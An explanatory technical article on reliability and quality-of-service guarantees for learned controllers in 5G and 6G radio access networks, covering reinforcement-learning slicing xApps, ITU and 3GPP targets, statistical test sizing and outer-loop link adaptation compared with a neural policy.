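# Reliability and quality-of-service guarantees for learned controllers in 5G and 6G radio access networks

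## Radio access networks, their service classes and their learned controllers

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones, cars, meters and other devices by radio. It consists mainly of base stations, each serving the devices in one or more surrounding areas called cells. The base stations connect to the core network, which checks subscribers' identities and passes their traffic to and from the internet. Capacity tends to run short in the radio part because all the devices in a cell share a fixed amount of spectrum, and the quality of each device's link changes from moment to moment as people move and obstacles weaken the signal.

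For decades engineers governed this sharing with hand-written rules. Operators and equipment vendors now leave some of the decisions to learned controllers, also called policies, which are trained models that map network measurements to control actions. Operators also promise their customers a certain quality of service, meaning a measurable rate, delay or loss. A guarantee here is a statement that such a quantity will stay within a limit for at least a given share of the time, provided certain conditions hold. Engineers can often justify a guarantee from the text of a hand-written rule, but a neural network has only thousands of numerical weights, so they have to justify its guarantees another way.

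### What a base station does in each time slot

A 5G base station divides time into slots of one millisecond or less and its spectrum into physical resource blocks (PRBs), the smallest unit of spectrum it assigns to a user. Each block spans twelve adjacent subcarriers. In 4G, each subcarrier is 15 kHz wide, so a block is 180 kHz wide and a 10 MHz channel holds 50 of them. 5G also permits wider subcarriers, which come with shorter slots.

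Packets for a device arrive from the core network and wait at the base station in a queue, or buffer. The scheduler is the function that decides which user gets which resource blocks in each slot. For traffic towards the devices, one slot goes roughly like this:

1. The scheduler looks up how much data is waiting for each device, and the latest report on radio quality that the device has sent back.
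2. It picks the devices to serve and gives each of them some resource blocks.
3. For each of these devices the base station chooses how many bits to pack into a radio symbol and how much redundancy to add. Engineers call this step link adaptation. A bold setting carries more data and fails more often.
4. The base station transmits a short control message, which tells each device where to find its data, and then the data.
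5. Each device checks whether its block arrived intact and reports back. If it did not, the base station retransmits, and the device combines the new copy with the damaged one.

The block error rate (BLER) is the share of blocks that arrive with errors. Uplink traffic follows the same pattern as downlink traffic, except that a device usually has to request capacity before it can send.

A packet's delay over the radio link is mostly the sum of its queueing time, its transmission time and the time for any retransmissions. More resource blocks shorten the queue. More redundancy makes retransmissions rarer but uses more blocks to send the same data, so higher reliability reduces capacity whether or not the controller is learned.

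Step 2 can use different scheduling rules. Under round robin (RR), users take turns. Proportional fair (PF) divides the rate each user could get now by the average rate that user has had recently, and serves the user with the highest ratio. A user who could get 6 Mbit/s after averaging 2 (a ratio of 3) is served before one who could get 20 after averaging 10 (a ratio of 2). Waterfilling (WF) raises allocations towards a common level, as water does in a vessel with an uneven floor, though implementations differ in which quantity they level.

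### Three service classes on one set of resource blocks

The 5G standards distinguish three broad classes of service, and each asks something different of the scheduler.

Enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB) is a service class typically used for video streaming. It needs a high data rate, but a late packet does little harm because the player buffers a few seconds of video.

Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) is for messages that lose their value if they come late, such as the warnings that self-driving cars exchange. The messages are short and the data rate is low, but nearly every packet has to arrive on time. There is time for few retransmissions, perhaps none, so the base station has to use cautious coding and keep some resource blocks free for traffic that may not come.

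Massive machine-type communication (mMTC) connects large numbers of simple devices, such as electricity meters that occasionally send a reading. Each device needs very little capacity, but it is difficult to serve so many of them and to communicate reliably with cheap hardware that may be in a basement.

In the experiments in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), each eMBB user has a constant 4 Mbit/s of traffic, while a URLLC user has 89.3 kbit/s and an mMTC user 44.6 kbit/s, both with packets arriving at random times. One eMBB user, such as a person watching video, therefore generates as much traffic as about 45 URLLC users, but URLLC traffic is much harder to serve well.

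Operators can keep the classes apart by slicing. A slice is a share of the network run as a separate logical network for one type of service. In the radio part, this mostly means reserving resource blocks. Each slice has its own blocks and scheduling rule, so a rush of video traffic cannot push out the car warnings. A customer who buys a slice may also get a service level agreement (SLA), which states the performance the operator promises. Reserving too many blocks for URLLC leaves some idle that streaming could have used, while reserving too few lets the URLLC queue grow. The right division changes with the traffic, which is why a controller that adjusts it continuously is useful.

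### Control loops inside and outside the base station

In a conventional network, engineers set slice shares and scheduling rules through the vendor's management software. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body of operators and vendors, publishes specifications that open these settings to independent applications. Its architecture splits the base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit that contains the slot-by-slot scheduler, and a central unit for slower functions. The RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform that hosts control applications, sits above these units. It has two parts that operate at different speeds.

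| Application | Where it runs | Time per decision | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC, usually in a data centre | Above 1 s | Performance records and logs from many sites | Policies for xApps, configuration changes |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Recent measurements from the central and distributed units | Settings such as slice shares and scheduling rules |
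| dApp | Central or distributed unit | Below 10 ms | Data too fast or too bulky to send elsewhere | Decisions at or near the pace of single slots |

Three interfaces carry this traffic. O1 links the operator's management platform to the network equipment, A1 takes policies from the slower RIC to the faster one, and E2 connects the faster RIC to the central and distributed units. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) describes dApps as an extension of the O-RAN architecture, so the dApp row differs in status from the other two.

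The control loops are nested. An rApp might learn from weeks of records that a business district empties at seven in the evening and pass down a policy that favours saving energy after that hour. Under that policy, an xApp adjusts slice shares several times a second, and the scheduler fills individual slots within those shares.

Many learned functions use none of these open interfaces, because vendors build them into the base station. According to Ericsson's *How to deploy AI in mobile networks*, link adaptation and scheduling have to finish within microseconds to milliseconds, so the model has to run close to the antenna. Ericsson leaves tasks that take seconds to weeks to rApps. In its evaluation of neural-network link adaptation, uncompressed models missed the time limit even on powerful graphics processors. Compressed models on the signal processors already in the base station did better,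 partly because they had less data to move. Placement also matters for guarantees, because an xApp's inputs and outputs cross a standard interface, where a third party can record, check or replace them. A third party usually needs the vendor's help to inspect a model embedded in the vendor's software in this way.

### A learned slicing policy, step by step

The running example from here on is an xApp described by Soundrarajan and colleagues. It controls three slices, one for each service class, and sends the base station a new configuration every 250 ms. It is trained with deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The example also illustrates each reinforcement learning term.

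The **state** is the situation in which the agent has to act. The xApp receives three measurements, or key performance indicators (KPIs), for every user of every slice: the bitrate, the number of packets transmitted, and the number of bytes waiting in the downlink buffer. The test cell in *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) has six users, so each reading contains 18 numbers. A small neural network called an autoencoder first compresses them into a shorter summary.

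These numbers are an **observation**, a partial view of the state. They do not include where the users are heading or how old the oldest waiting packet is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists delayed and aggregated measurements among the practical difficulties for such controllers. This agent's inputs also leave out packet delay, so the buffer size has to serve as a proxy. A 2,000-byte queue takes 16 ms to empty at 1 Mbit/s and 32 ms at half that rate, although the buffer size is the same in both cases.

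For each slice, the agent's **action** sets the number of resource blocks and one of the three scheduling rules (RR, PF or WF). In the six-user cell, the base station allocates 50 blocks in 17 groups. If every group is used and each slice gets at least one, there are 120 ways to divide the groups and 27 ways to assign the rules, which gives 3,240 possible actions at every step. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* compares agents that set only the rules, only the blocks, or both. The agent that sets both performs best because it has more to adjust.

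The **reward** is the number that tells the training algorithm how well things went. In that comparison all three agents aim for high eMBB throughput, many transmitted mMTC packets and a small URLLC buffer. Such goals need combining into one number, and *REAL* (2025) shows a common way of doing it, a weighted sum with one term per slice:

R = α₁ · r(URLLC) + α₂ · r(eMBB) + α₃ · r(mMTC)

The weights α express how much each slice matters. In this weighted sum, a large enough gain in video throughput can offset a longer URLLC queue, and the formula has no threshold beyond which the queue is unacceptable. The choice of reward can also change the agent's overall behavior. Soundrarajan and colleagues study two agents for the same slicing task, one rewarded for eMBB bitrate and the other for keeping the buffer small.

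The **policy** is the trained network that turns an observation into an action. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γ·R₁ + γ²·R₂ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead, which is 2.5 seconds in this example, counts for about a third of an immediate one. Because later rewards count, an agent can learn to clear a queue before it causes trouble. Both *REAL* and *PACIFISTA* (2024), a study of conflicts between xApps, train their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains two networks together, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes the actor somewhat more likely to repeat it, but limits how much a single update can change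 the policy.

Suppose the agent has given 30 blocks to streaming, 8 to URLLC and 12 to the meters when a line of connected cars arrives at a junction. URLLC traffic triples and its queue starts to grow at once. The next measurements may be almost 250 ms away, and with one-millisecond slots the scheduler will fill up to 250 slots before they arrive, each with only eight blocks for the cars. The agent then receives the larger buffer figure and might move six blocks over from streaming, but by that time many of the packets this was meant to help have already been delivered, late or on time. A policy at this level sets the conditions under which packets travel, so any guarantee about individual packets must also account for the scheduler.

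The 250 ms interval comes partly from the tools. Researchers often run srsRAN, an open-source base station, on Colosseum, a large radio emulator. *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (2025) attributes its 250 ms step to srsRAN, which updates its internal state four times a second. *REAL* gathers its measurements every 500 ms. The O-RAN limits allow an xApp to act as often as every 10 ms.

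Lu and colleagues argue generally for using DRL here because network conditions are random, each allocation affects later queues, and DRL needs neither a full mathematical model of the network nor labelled examples of the correct action. They also acknowledge that conventional optimisation and hand-written rules remain effective where operating conditions are well defined. Learned controllers can also be built without reinforcement learning, for example by training a model on past data to predict radio quality and acting when the prediction crosses a threshold.

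### Learned control in live networks

By late 2026 learned control has reached commercial networks mainly through vendors' own base-station software. In November Ericsson's chief technology officer said that about 60,000 nodes were running such software, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). In May Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale commercial trials of a neural-network scheduler on T-Mobile's live traffic. Third-party applications are at an earlier stage. AT&T put an outside developer's rApp on its live network in July 2025, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025), but many operators have found the move to O-RAN slower than they expected, as the O-RAN Alliance acknowledges in *Multiple operators are getting their hands dirty deploying O-RAN based networks*. Network slicing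 is already sold commercially, with 106 offerings from 46 providers according to IEEE Techblog, but the slicing agent in the running example was trained on an emulator.

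## Quality-of-service targets and the evidence needed to check them

An operator that sells a slice has to put numerical targets in the agreement, and it can start from those published by two organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, sets minimum performance levels for each generation of mobile radio. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the 5G specifications, sets delay and loss targets for individual traffic streams. The ITU figures are better known, but the 3GPP ones are closer to what a scheduler works with.

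### The ITU's minimum requirements

IMT-2020 is the ITU's official name for 5G. To qualify, a radio technology has to meet the values in the ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017), which include these:

| Class | Minimum value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| eMBB | 100 Mbit/s downlink and 50 Mbit/s uplink per user | 95 percent of users get at least this much, in a dense urban area |
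| eMBB | 4 ms one-way delay over the radio link | One user in the cell, very small packets |
| URLLC | 1 ms one-way delay over the radio link | One user in the cell, very small packets |
| URLLC | 99.999 percent of 32-byte packets delivered within 1 ms | Signal quality of the coverage edge |
| mMTC | 1,000,000 devices per square kilometre | 99 percent of messages arrive within 10 s |

The conditions attached to these targets matter as much as the values. In the dense urban setting used for the eMBB rate, the ITU requires a downlink efficiency of only 0.225 bit/s per hertz for the 5th-percentile user, so reaching 100 Mbit/s at that efficiency takes about 444 MHz of spectrum. The 10 MHz channel in the slicing example would give the same user 2.25 Mbit/s. The mMTC figure is based on each device sending one message every two hours, or about 140 messages a second from a million devices.

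IAFI's *Further updates to the working document towards preliminary draft new Report* (2025), a working text for the 6G tests from an Indian member organisation of the ITU, copies out the 5G method for checking URLLC reliability:

1. The evaluator simulates a whole network with users scattered over it, and records the ratio of signal to interference and noise for each user.
2. The evaluator takes the 5th percentile of those ratios, the value that 95 percent of users exceed, to represent the coverage edge.
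3. The evaluator simulates a single link at that ratio and counts the share of packets that get through within the time limit, retransmissions included.

A technology passes if the share is at least 99.999 percent in either uplink or downlink, and either with or without a clear line of sight between antenna and device. The last step follows one link, so no other user's traffic is waiting ahead of the packet. The 1 ms delay requirement also excludes queueing because it assumes a single user. Both figures therefore describe the radio link, while a learned slicing controller mostly affects the queue.

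The ITU warns that its 5G requirements do not describe how a technology might perform in actual deployments, and repeats the warning in *Requirements, evaluation criteria and submission templates for the development of IMT-2020* (2017). An operator therefore cannot promise a customer a given level of service just because 5G met them.

The 6G requirements will also set minimum levels without guaranteeing performance in deployed networks, according to the ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). An ITU working party agreed on 20 requirements in February 2026, under the name IMT-2030, and sent the draft for approval to its parent body, Study Group 5, at a meeting set for 1 December 2026. Public reports up to 5 December did not make clear whether the group had approved it. Lee, in *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, counts 14 requirements carried over from 5G and six new ones, which include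 resilience, sensing and AI-related requirements, while the ITU counts seven as new. Standards bodies can submit candidate technologies from February 2027, and the ITU plans to finish the specifications by June 2030.

The ITU is sharing the draft only with the members working on it until it is approved. The nearest public figures are the research targets that the ITU published earlier: reliability between 99.999 and 99.99999 percent (at the strict end, at most one failed packet in 10 million), delay between 0.1 and 1 ms, and between one million and 100 million devices per square kilometre. These are ranges for investigation, and the minimum requirements could fall anywhere within them.

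### The 3GPP targets for a single flow

3GPP divides traffic into flows, each a stream of packets that the network treats alike. The targets apply to each flow separately, 3GPP specifies, and cover the path between the device and the user plane function (UPF), the core-network gateway to the internet or a company's own network. Each standard type of flow has a number, the 5G QoS identifier (5QI), with a packet delay budget and a packet error rate attached. Three rows of the table differ sharply:

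| 5QI | Example services | Type of flow | Delay budget | Left for the radio network | Packet error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice calls | Guaranteed bit rate | 100 ms | 80 ms | 1 in 100 |
| 9 | Web pages, e-mail, buffered video | No guaranteed bit rate | 300 ms | 280 ms | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 85 | High-voltage electricity distribution, remote driving | Delay-critical, guaranteed bit rate | 5 ms | 3 ms | 1 in 100,000 |

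The fifth column comes from subtracting a fixed allowance for the core network, 20 ms in the first two rows and 2 ms in the last.

Web pages have a stricter error-rate target than the electricity grid, but the two targets treat late packets differently. In a delay-critical flow, such as one for the electricity grid, a packet that exceeds its delay budget counts as lost. For voice and web flows, the budget is what 3GPP calls a "soft upper bound", so a late packet is not an error and the network may still deliver it. The base station therefore has time for many retransmissions, and an error rate of one in a million is not hard to reach. A separate rule requires 98 percent of a voice flow's packets to arrive within the budget, as long as the flow keeps to its guaranteed rate. For web traffic, the 98 percent is only a recommendation, and only for an uncongested network.

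Suppose a log shows 1,000 packets, of which 15 arrived late and none went missing. A voice flow with this log meets its target, because 1.5 percent of packets were late and the limit is 2 percent. For a 5QI 85 flow, late packets count as errors, so the error rate is 1,500 times the permitted rate.

Late packets count as lost only while the flow stays within its guaranteed bit rate and sends no more than a set burst (255 bytes for 5QI 85) in a period equal to the delay budget. An agreement that omits this condition sets a stricter target than the standard. The condition depends only on the flow's own traffic, so if URLLC traffic triples because more cars arrive at a junction, the target still applies to every flow that stays within its own limits.

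### Forms that a target can take

These targets have different mathematical forms, and a method that guarantees one form may provide no guarantee for another. In the table, D is a packet's delay, d is a limit on that delay, and c is 1 if the frame sent at time t is late and 0 otherwise.

| Form | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[D] ≤ d | Average delay of at most 1 ms |
| Percentile | q-th percentile of D ≤ d | 98 percent of voice packets within 100 ms |
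| Chance constraint | P(D > d) ≤ ε | At most a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 1 ms |
| Time average | (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T ≤ ε, for long T | At most 1 percent of frames late over a month |
| Per-window limit | At most k late frames in any W consecutive frames | At most 2 late in any 100 |
| Worst case | D ≤ d, always | No packet ever later than 1 ms |

A mean is the easiest of these to estimate but gives the weakest protection. For a non-negative delay D, Markov's inequality gives P(D > d) ≤ E[D] / d. A mean delay of 0.5 ms therefore guarantees only that at most half the packets take longer than 1 ms. For the same bound to guarantee that at most 1 in 100,000 packets take longer than 1 ms, the mean would have to be at most 10 nanoseconds. Any better bound needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

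The percentile and the chance constraint are the same condition if they refer to the same set of packets, but engineers often use them differently. They compute a percentile from a pooled log, whereas a chance constraint in control theory usually has to hold in each state the controller meets: P(D > d | state) ≤ ε. The per-state condition is much stricter. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000, and the policy fails only during a rare traffic pattern that occurs once in 50,000 packets. If it fails half the time in that pattern, the pooled failure rate is 1 in 100,000, which meets the target, but the failure rate within the pattern is 50,000 times the limit.

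A time average covers one long run of a network, while a mean covers many possible runs. The two agree if the single run includes each situation in the same proportion as the many runs do, which may take months for a cell in a stadium. Constrained training mostly uses limits on averages, as a later section explains.

No one can guarantee a maximum packet delay over a radio link without assuming bounds on fading and noise, because a signal can fade to almost any depth and noise has no upper limit. Worst-case limits do make sense for quantities the controller sets itself. For example, a few lines of code can ensure that the URLLC slice never gets fewer than eight resource blocks.

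### Spread-out and consecutive failures

An average on-time rate doesn't show whether late frames come in a row, which can determine whether a machine keeps running. Suppose a factory robot receives one command frame every millisecond, and ten frames in 1,000 arrive too late to use, so 99 percent are on time. If the late frames are spread out, one in every hundred, the robot repeats its last command for a millisecond each time and carries on. If all ten come in a row, the robot goes 10 ms without a valid command, and it will halt if it is designed to do so after three missed frames in a row.

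A per-window limit distinguishes the two patterns. If at most two frames in any 100 consecutive ones may be late, the spread-out pattern passes because every window contains exactly one late frame, while the consecutive pattern fails because some windows contain ten. The window length is therefore part of the guarantee. A short window protects against bursts, but it also makes the controller keep more capacity idle, because good periods outside the window can't offset a bad one within it.

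Standard targets often average performance over windows longer than the interruptions an application can tolerate. 3GPP measures the guaranteed bit rate over a default window of 2,000 ms, so a flow that receives no data for one second and twice its guaranteed rate for the next still meets the target.

### Whose packets, and measured how

Each percentage is also taken over a particular population. The ITU's eMBB rate is a percentile over users, so the requirement can be met even if one user in twenty gets less. The URLLC figure is a percentage of packets at one signal quality, and it does not cover the 5 percent of users with worse signal. 3GPP's error rate applies to the packets of one flow.

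A slice can meet its reliability target while one of its users gets poor service. Suppose each of 100 users in a slice receives 100,000 packets. One user, in a basement, loses 100 packets and the others lose none. The slice has lost 100 packets in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000, which meets a URLLC target stated per slice, but the user in the basement has lost 1 in 1,000. A slice-wide reward does not penalise concentrating losses on one user. A learned controller that maximises such a reward may well produce this outcome, because users with poor signal need the most resource blocks per delivered packet.

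The slicing agent uses buffer size as a proxy for delay. Little's law relates their means exactly in a steady queue with no losses, where the mean amount waiting equals the arrival rate times the mean delay. A URLLC user with 89.3 kbit/s of traffic receives about 11 bytes per millisecond, so a mean delay of 1 ms corresponds to a mean buffer of 11 bytes, about a third of one 32-byte packet. The law gives no delay percentiles, and it fails while the queue is growing, when a delay estimate would be most useful for control.

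Discarded packets cause a worse problem because they shrink the buffer. 3GPP lets the network either deliver or discard a delay-critical packet that has exceeded its delay budget. If the base station discards it, an agent rewarded for a small URLLC buffer is rewarded for losing a packet, and an engineer monitoring buffer size sees an apparent improvement. It is safer to measure the age of the oldest waiting packet and count discards separately. Checking the 3GPP target still requires delays recorded at the device and the gateway, because the target applies there.

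### The size of a test without failures

Suppose an engineer has settled on a chance constraint and wants to show by testing that a controller meets it. Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate. If the true rate were p and packets failed independently of one another, the chance of sending n packets without a single failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer picks n large enough to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

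(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Here, 95 percent confidence means that if all n packets go through without a failure, either the failure rate is below p or something has happened that had at most a 5 percent chance.

| Failure rate to rule out | Packets without a failure | Time at one packet per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.3 s |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 5 minutes |
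| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 8.3 hours |

A test plan can also allow for failures, provided the engineer fixes the number beforehand. Allowing one failure raises the number of packets required from 300,000 to about 474,000, and allowing two raises it to about 630,000. Similar arithmetic limits what a calibration set of a given size can support.

The test takes only five minutes, but it is hard to pass. A controller with a true failure rate of 2 in a million, five times better than required, gets through 300,000 packets without a failure only 55 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, it needs a rate of about 1.7 in 10 million, nearly 60 times better than required. The operator can achieve this by reserving more blocks and using more cautious coding, which leaves less capacity for other traffic, or it can run a longer test that allows some failures.

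Testing many versions of a policy and keeping whichever passes weakens the evidence. If a team tests 20 versions that all have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Because reinforcement learning produces many versions, the team should choose among them on one set of data and run the final test once on another.

### Why failures that come together lengthen the test

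Packet failures over a radio link are correlated, although the calculation assumed they were independent. A device receives the same signal by several paths because it reflects off walls and vehicles, and the copies reinforce or cancel each other depending on the device's exact position. Cancellation causes a deep fade. The pattern changes over roughly half a wavelength, which is 4.3 cm at 3.5 GHz. A person walking at 1 metre per second takes about 43 ms to cover that distance, so at one packet per millisecond, about 43 consecutive packets are sent over nearly the same channel.

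In the extreme case, where the fade alone decides whether a packet fails, 43 packets give only as much information as one. The engineer then needs 300,000 separate fades instead of 300,000 packets, so the test takes about 3.6 hours instead of 5 minutes. Checking a failure rate of 1 in 10 million takes about 15 days instead of 8.3 hours. Real links fall between this case and full independence, since noise varies from packet to packet. Slower changes in the channel make the problem worse. A building may block the signal for 20 metres of a walk. A sensor bolted to a machine may keep the same channel for days, and a long test on it shows little beyond how well that one position works.

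A learned controller is another source of correlation between packets. The slicing agent holds each configuration for 250 ms, so 250 consecutive packets share one decision. If failures come mainly from bad decisions, the test requires 300,000 independent decisions, or about 21 hours. The true figure is higher because each decision affects the queue at the start of the next, so the decisions are not independent.

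Engineers can shorten the test by measuring many devices at once, far enough apart that their signals fade independently. A hundred devices collect a hundred times as many fades per hour. But the result is an average over the hundred positions, which can hide poor service at one of them, as with the basement user. The devices also share a cell, so a burst of video traffic or one bad slice allocation delays all of them together. Engineers can account for this by counting clusters of failures instead of packets, but only if the log contains failures.

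### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test without failures uses only whether each packet arrived on time, but the recorded delays hold more information. If the limit is 1 ms and the slowest of 100,000 packets took 0.6 ms, the controller is probably further from failure than one whose slowest packet took 0.99 ms. Extreme-value statistics uses the longest recorded delays to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in the data.

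The common version works with peaks over a threshold. The engineer picks a threshold u well below the limit, keeps only the delays above it, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excess. The estimated chance of a delay beyond some value x is then

P(D > x) ≈ ζ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the share of packets above the threshold, σ is the scale of the excess, and ξ is the shape, which determines how heavy the tail is. The tail falls off exponentially when ξ is zero and more slowly when ξ is positive, and the delay has a finite maximum when ξ is negative. This curve is used because a theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a very wide range of distributions, the distribution of the excess approaches this form as the threshold rises.

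Take 100,000 packets, of which 1,000 exceed a threshold of 0.5 ms, so that ζ is 0.01, and suppose the fitted scale is 0.05 ms. The estimated chance of exceeding 1 ms depends heavily on the shape:

- With ξ = 0 it is about 0.5 in a million.
- With ξ = 0.1 it is about 10 in a million, right at the URLLC limit.
- With ξ = 0.2 it is about 41 in a million, four times over the limit.

The fit also has sampling error. If it gives ξ = 0, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 4 in a million, so 100 seconds of data are enough to show that the URLLC limit is met, while the plain count needs 5 minutes. If it gives ξ = 0.1, the bound is roughly 24 in a million, which is hardly better than the 30 in a million that 100,000 packets without a failure would support with no curve. So the method saves a lot of testing only when the tail is light.

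The gain depends on assumptions that engineers can only partly check from the data. The excesses have to be independent, or the engineer has to keep only the largest from each cluster, which brings back the problem of correlated fading. Conditions have to stay the same throughout the test. The threshold has to be high enough for the theorem to apply but low enough to leave sufficient data. Packet delay is also hard to fit with a smooth curve, because each retransmission adds a fixed amount and the delays bunch at a few values. The signal-to-noise ratio varies more smoothly and suits the method better, but it does not include queueing delay.

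For a learned controller, the most important assumption is that rare failures have the same cause as the near-failures in the log. This is often true of deep fades, which are more severe versions of ordinary ones. But a neural network can behave well on all the test traffic and then allocate too few blocks when it meets a combination of loads outside its training data. Delays between 0.5 and 1 ms don't indicate this risk, and the probability that the fitted curve assigns to such a failure is unrelated to how often it happens.

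## Why learned policies complicate guarantees

For some controllers, engineers can derive the long-run error rate from the control rule before running a test. The best-known example is outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), which has been the industry standard since 3G, according to *SALAD* (Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues, 2025). OLLA corrects link adaptation, the base station's choice of bit rate and redundancy for each transmission. Its guarantee is modest but can be proved in a few lines of algebra, while a neural network that does the same job has no equivalent guarantee.

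### A guarantee that follows from the rule

A base station stores a table of expected block error rates for each transmission setting and each ratio of signal to interference and noise. It uses this table and the ratio reported by the device to pick the fastest setting that meets its error target. Because the reports are coarse and slightly out of date, OLLA first adds a correction, the offset, to the reported ratio. Both are in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten. OLLA raises the offset by a small step u after each successful transmission and lowers it by a larger step d after each failure.

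Let p be the block error rate. The average change in the offset per transmission is then

(1 − p)·u − p·d

When the offset has stopped drifting up or down, this average is zero, which gives

p = u / (u + d)

With u = 0.1 dB and d = 0.9 dB, the error rate is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10 percent. Nine successes raise the offset by 0.9 dB, and one failure lowers it by the same amount. If fewer than one block in ten fails, the offset rises, so the base station picks more aggressive settings and failures become more common.

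Counting failures gives a stronger result. Suppose N of T transmissions fail, while the offset moves from Δ₀ to Δ_T. Then Δ_T − Δ₀ = u·(T − N) − d·N, and rearranging gives

N/T = u/(u + d) + (Δ₀ − Δ_T) / ((u + d)·T)

The second term shrinks as T grows, provided the offset stays within some range. If the offset ends at most 30 dB below its starting point, the error rate with these steps is at most 13 percent over 1,000 transmissions and 10.03 percent over 100,000. The calculation does not assume a steady channel or independent failures. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a similar bound for a rule of the same form that adjusts a predictor's error rate, and the bound holds for any sequence of data. *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies such a rule to radio. A later section uses this kind of rule to calibrate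 black-box controllers.

The main assumption is that the offset stays bounded. A meter in a basement can break it, because even the most robust setting may fail more than one time in ten. The offset then falls without end while the error rate stays above the target. Showing that the offset settles near the correct value takes further assumptions, which Wiesmayr and colleagues list as a fixed signal report, immediate feedback and an unchanging channel. *StreamOptix* (2024) proves convergence for a link with stationary conditions if the two steps add up to less than about 4.9. On real links, conditions change and feedback arrives late.

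The guarantee also covers only the time average, so it permits bursts of failures. If a passing van weakens the signal by 9 dB between two reports, OLLA needs about ten failures to lower the offset, and then about 90 successes to raise it again after the van has gone. Larger steps shorten both periods but make the offset swing more when the channel is steady. Wiesmayr and colleagues tested OLLA over the air with a commercial phone while a rotating panel repeatedly blocked the phone's signal. OLLA kept the error rate at 10 percent over the whole connection, but the rate in windows of about 250 ms fluctuated around that value.

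OLLA works poorly with strict error-rate targets. For a target of 1 in 100,000 and a failure step of 0.9 dB, the success step has to be about 0.000009 dB. After a single failure, OLLA then needs 100,000 successes to recover, which takes 100 seconds at one packet per millisecond. *Vector Similarity Search-Based MCS Selection in Massive Multi-User MIMO-OFDM* (2026) warns that OLLA may not track the channel, or even converge, when the target is very low. Even a 1 percent target can cause trouble. In *LOLLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated runs of 1,000 slots, or half a second, with that target, and OLLA's error rate was 2.6 percent. If the failure step was 1 dB, their default, the formula above puts the offset about 16 dB below its starting point at the end of an average run, so OLLA was probably still adjusting.

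### A learned policy without an error target

Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, replaced OLLA with a neural network. The four researchers work at Ericsson. The network's inputs include the device's recent quality reports, the outcomes of its recent transmissions, the amount of data waiting for it and a description of the surrounding cells. Its output is an estimate, for each of 28 settings, of the total reward that will follow, and the base station uses the setting with the highest estimate. For the n-th attempt to deliver a packet, the reward is

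r = SE after a success, and r = −α·n after a failure

SE is the spectral efficiency, the number of bits delivered per unit of spectrum and time, measured over the resources used in all attempts so far. The weight α sets how heavily a failure counts. The inputs include individual successes and failures, but neither the inputs nor the reward include an error-rate target, and the policy has no direct control over the error rate.

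The team trained the policy in a simulator on 240,000 five-second scenarios, about 3 billion samples in all, with randomly drawn cell sizes, bandwidths, transmit powers, loads, kinds of traffic and user speeds. It trained a second, specialised policy with the same network only on users who always have data waiting, which engineers call full-buffer traffic. Both policies used α = 0.5. The team then compared them with an OLLA controller set to 10 percent in five benchmarks whose exact conditions were not in the training data:

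| Benchmark | Result for the generalised policy |
|---|---|
| One cell, one user, 40 m to 1,250 m from the antenna | 2 to 5.5 percent more throughput than OLLA |
| Three cells, full-buffer traffic | About 10 percent more than OLLA |
| Three cells, bursty eMBB traffic | Ahead of OLLA, with a gain of about 4× over the specialised policy |
| Three cells, users moving at 100 to 200 km/h | About 20 percent more than OLLA |
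| Nine cells, file transfers mixed with chat | Ahead of OLLA, with a gain of about 2× over the specialised policy |

The margin is small in the first benchmark because OLLA already comes close to the capacity of a single undisturbed link.

Demirel and colleagues then retrained the generalised policy with other values of the weight α. At α = 0 failures carry no penalty, so the policy picks aggressive settings and relies on retransmissions. Spectral efficiency is highest here, about 40 percent above OLLA for the fast-moving users, but the error rate reaches double digits and throughput falls because the retransmissions take time. At α = 2 the error rate drops to low single digits, and the gain in spectral efficiency for those users shrinks to about 15 percent. Throughput peaks near α = 0.5. An engineer who needs an error rate of 1 percent therefore cannot set it directly, but has to train a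 policy at some α, measure the error rate, and repeat. The measurement holds only for conditions like those in the test.

### No readable rule

The derivation for OLLA uses two properties that are clear from its rule: each failure lowers the offset by a fixed amount, and a lower offset never leads to a more aggressive setting. The Ericsson network has more than 330,000 weights, and an engineer cannot read either property from them or tell whether ten failures in a row will make the next setting more cautious.

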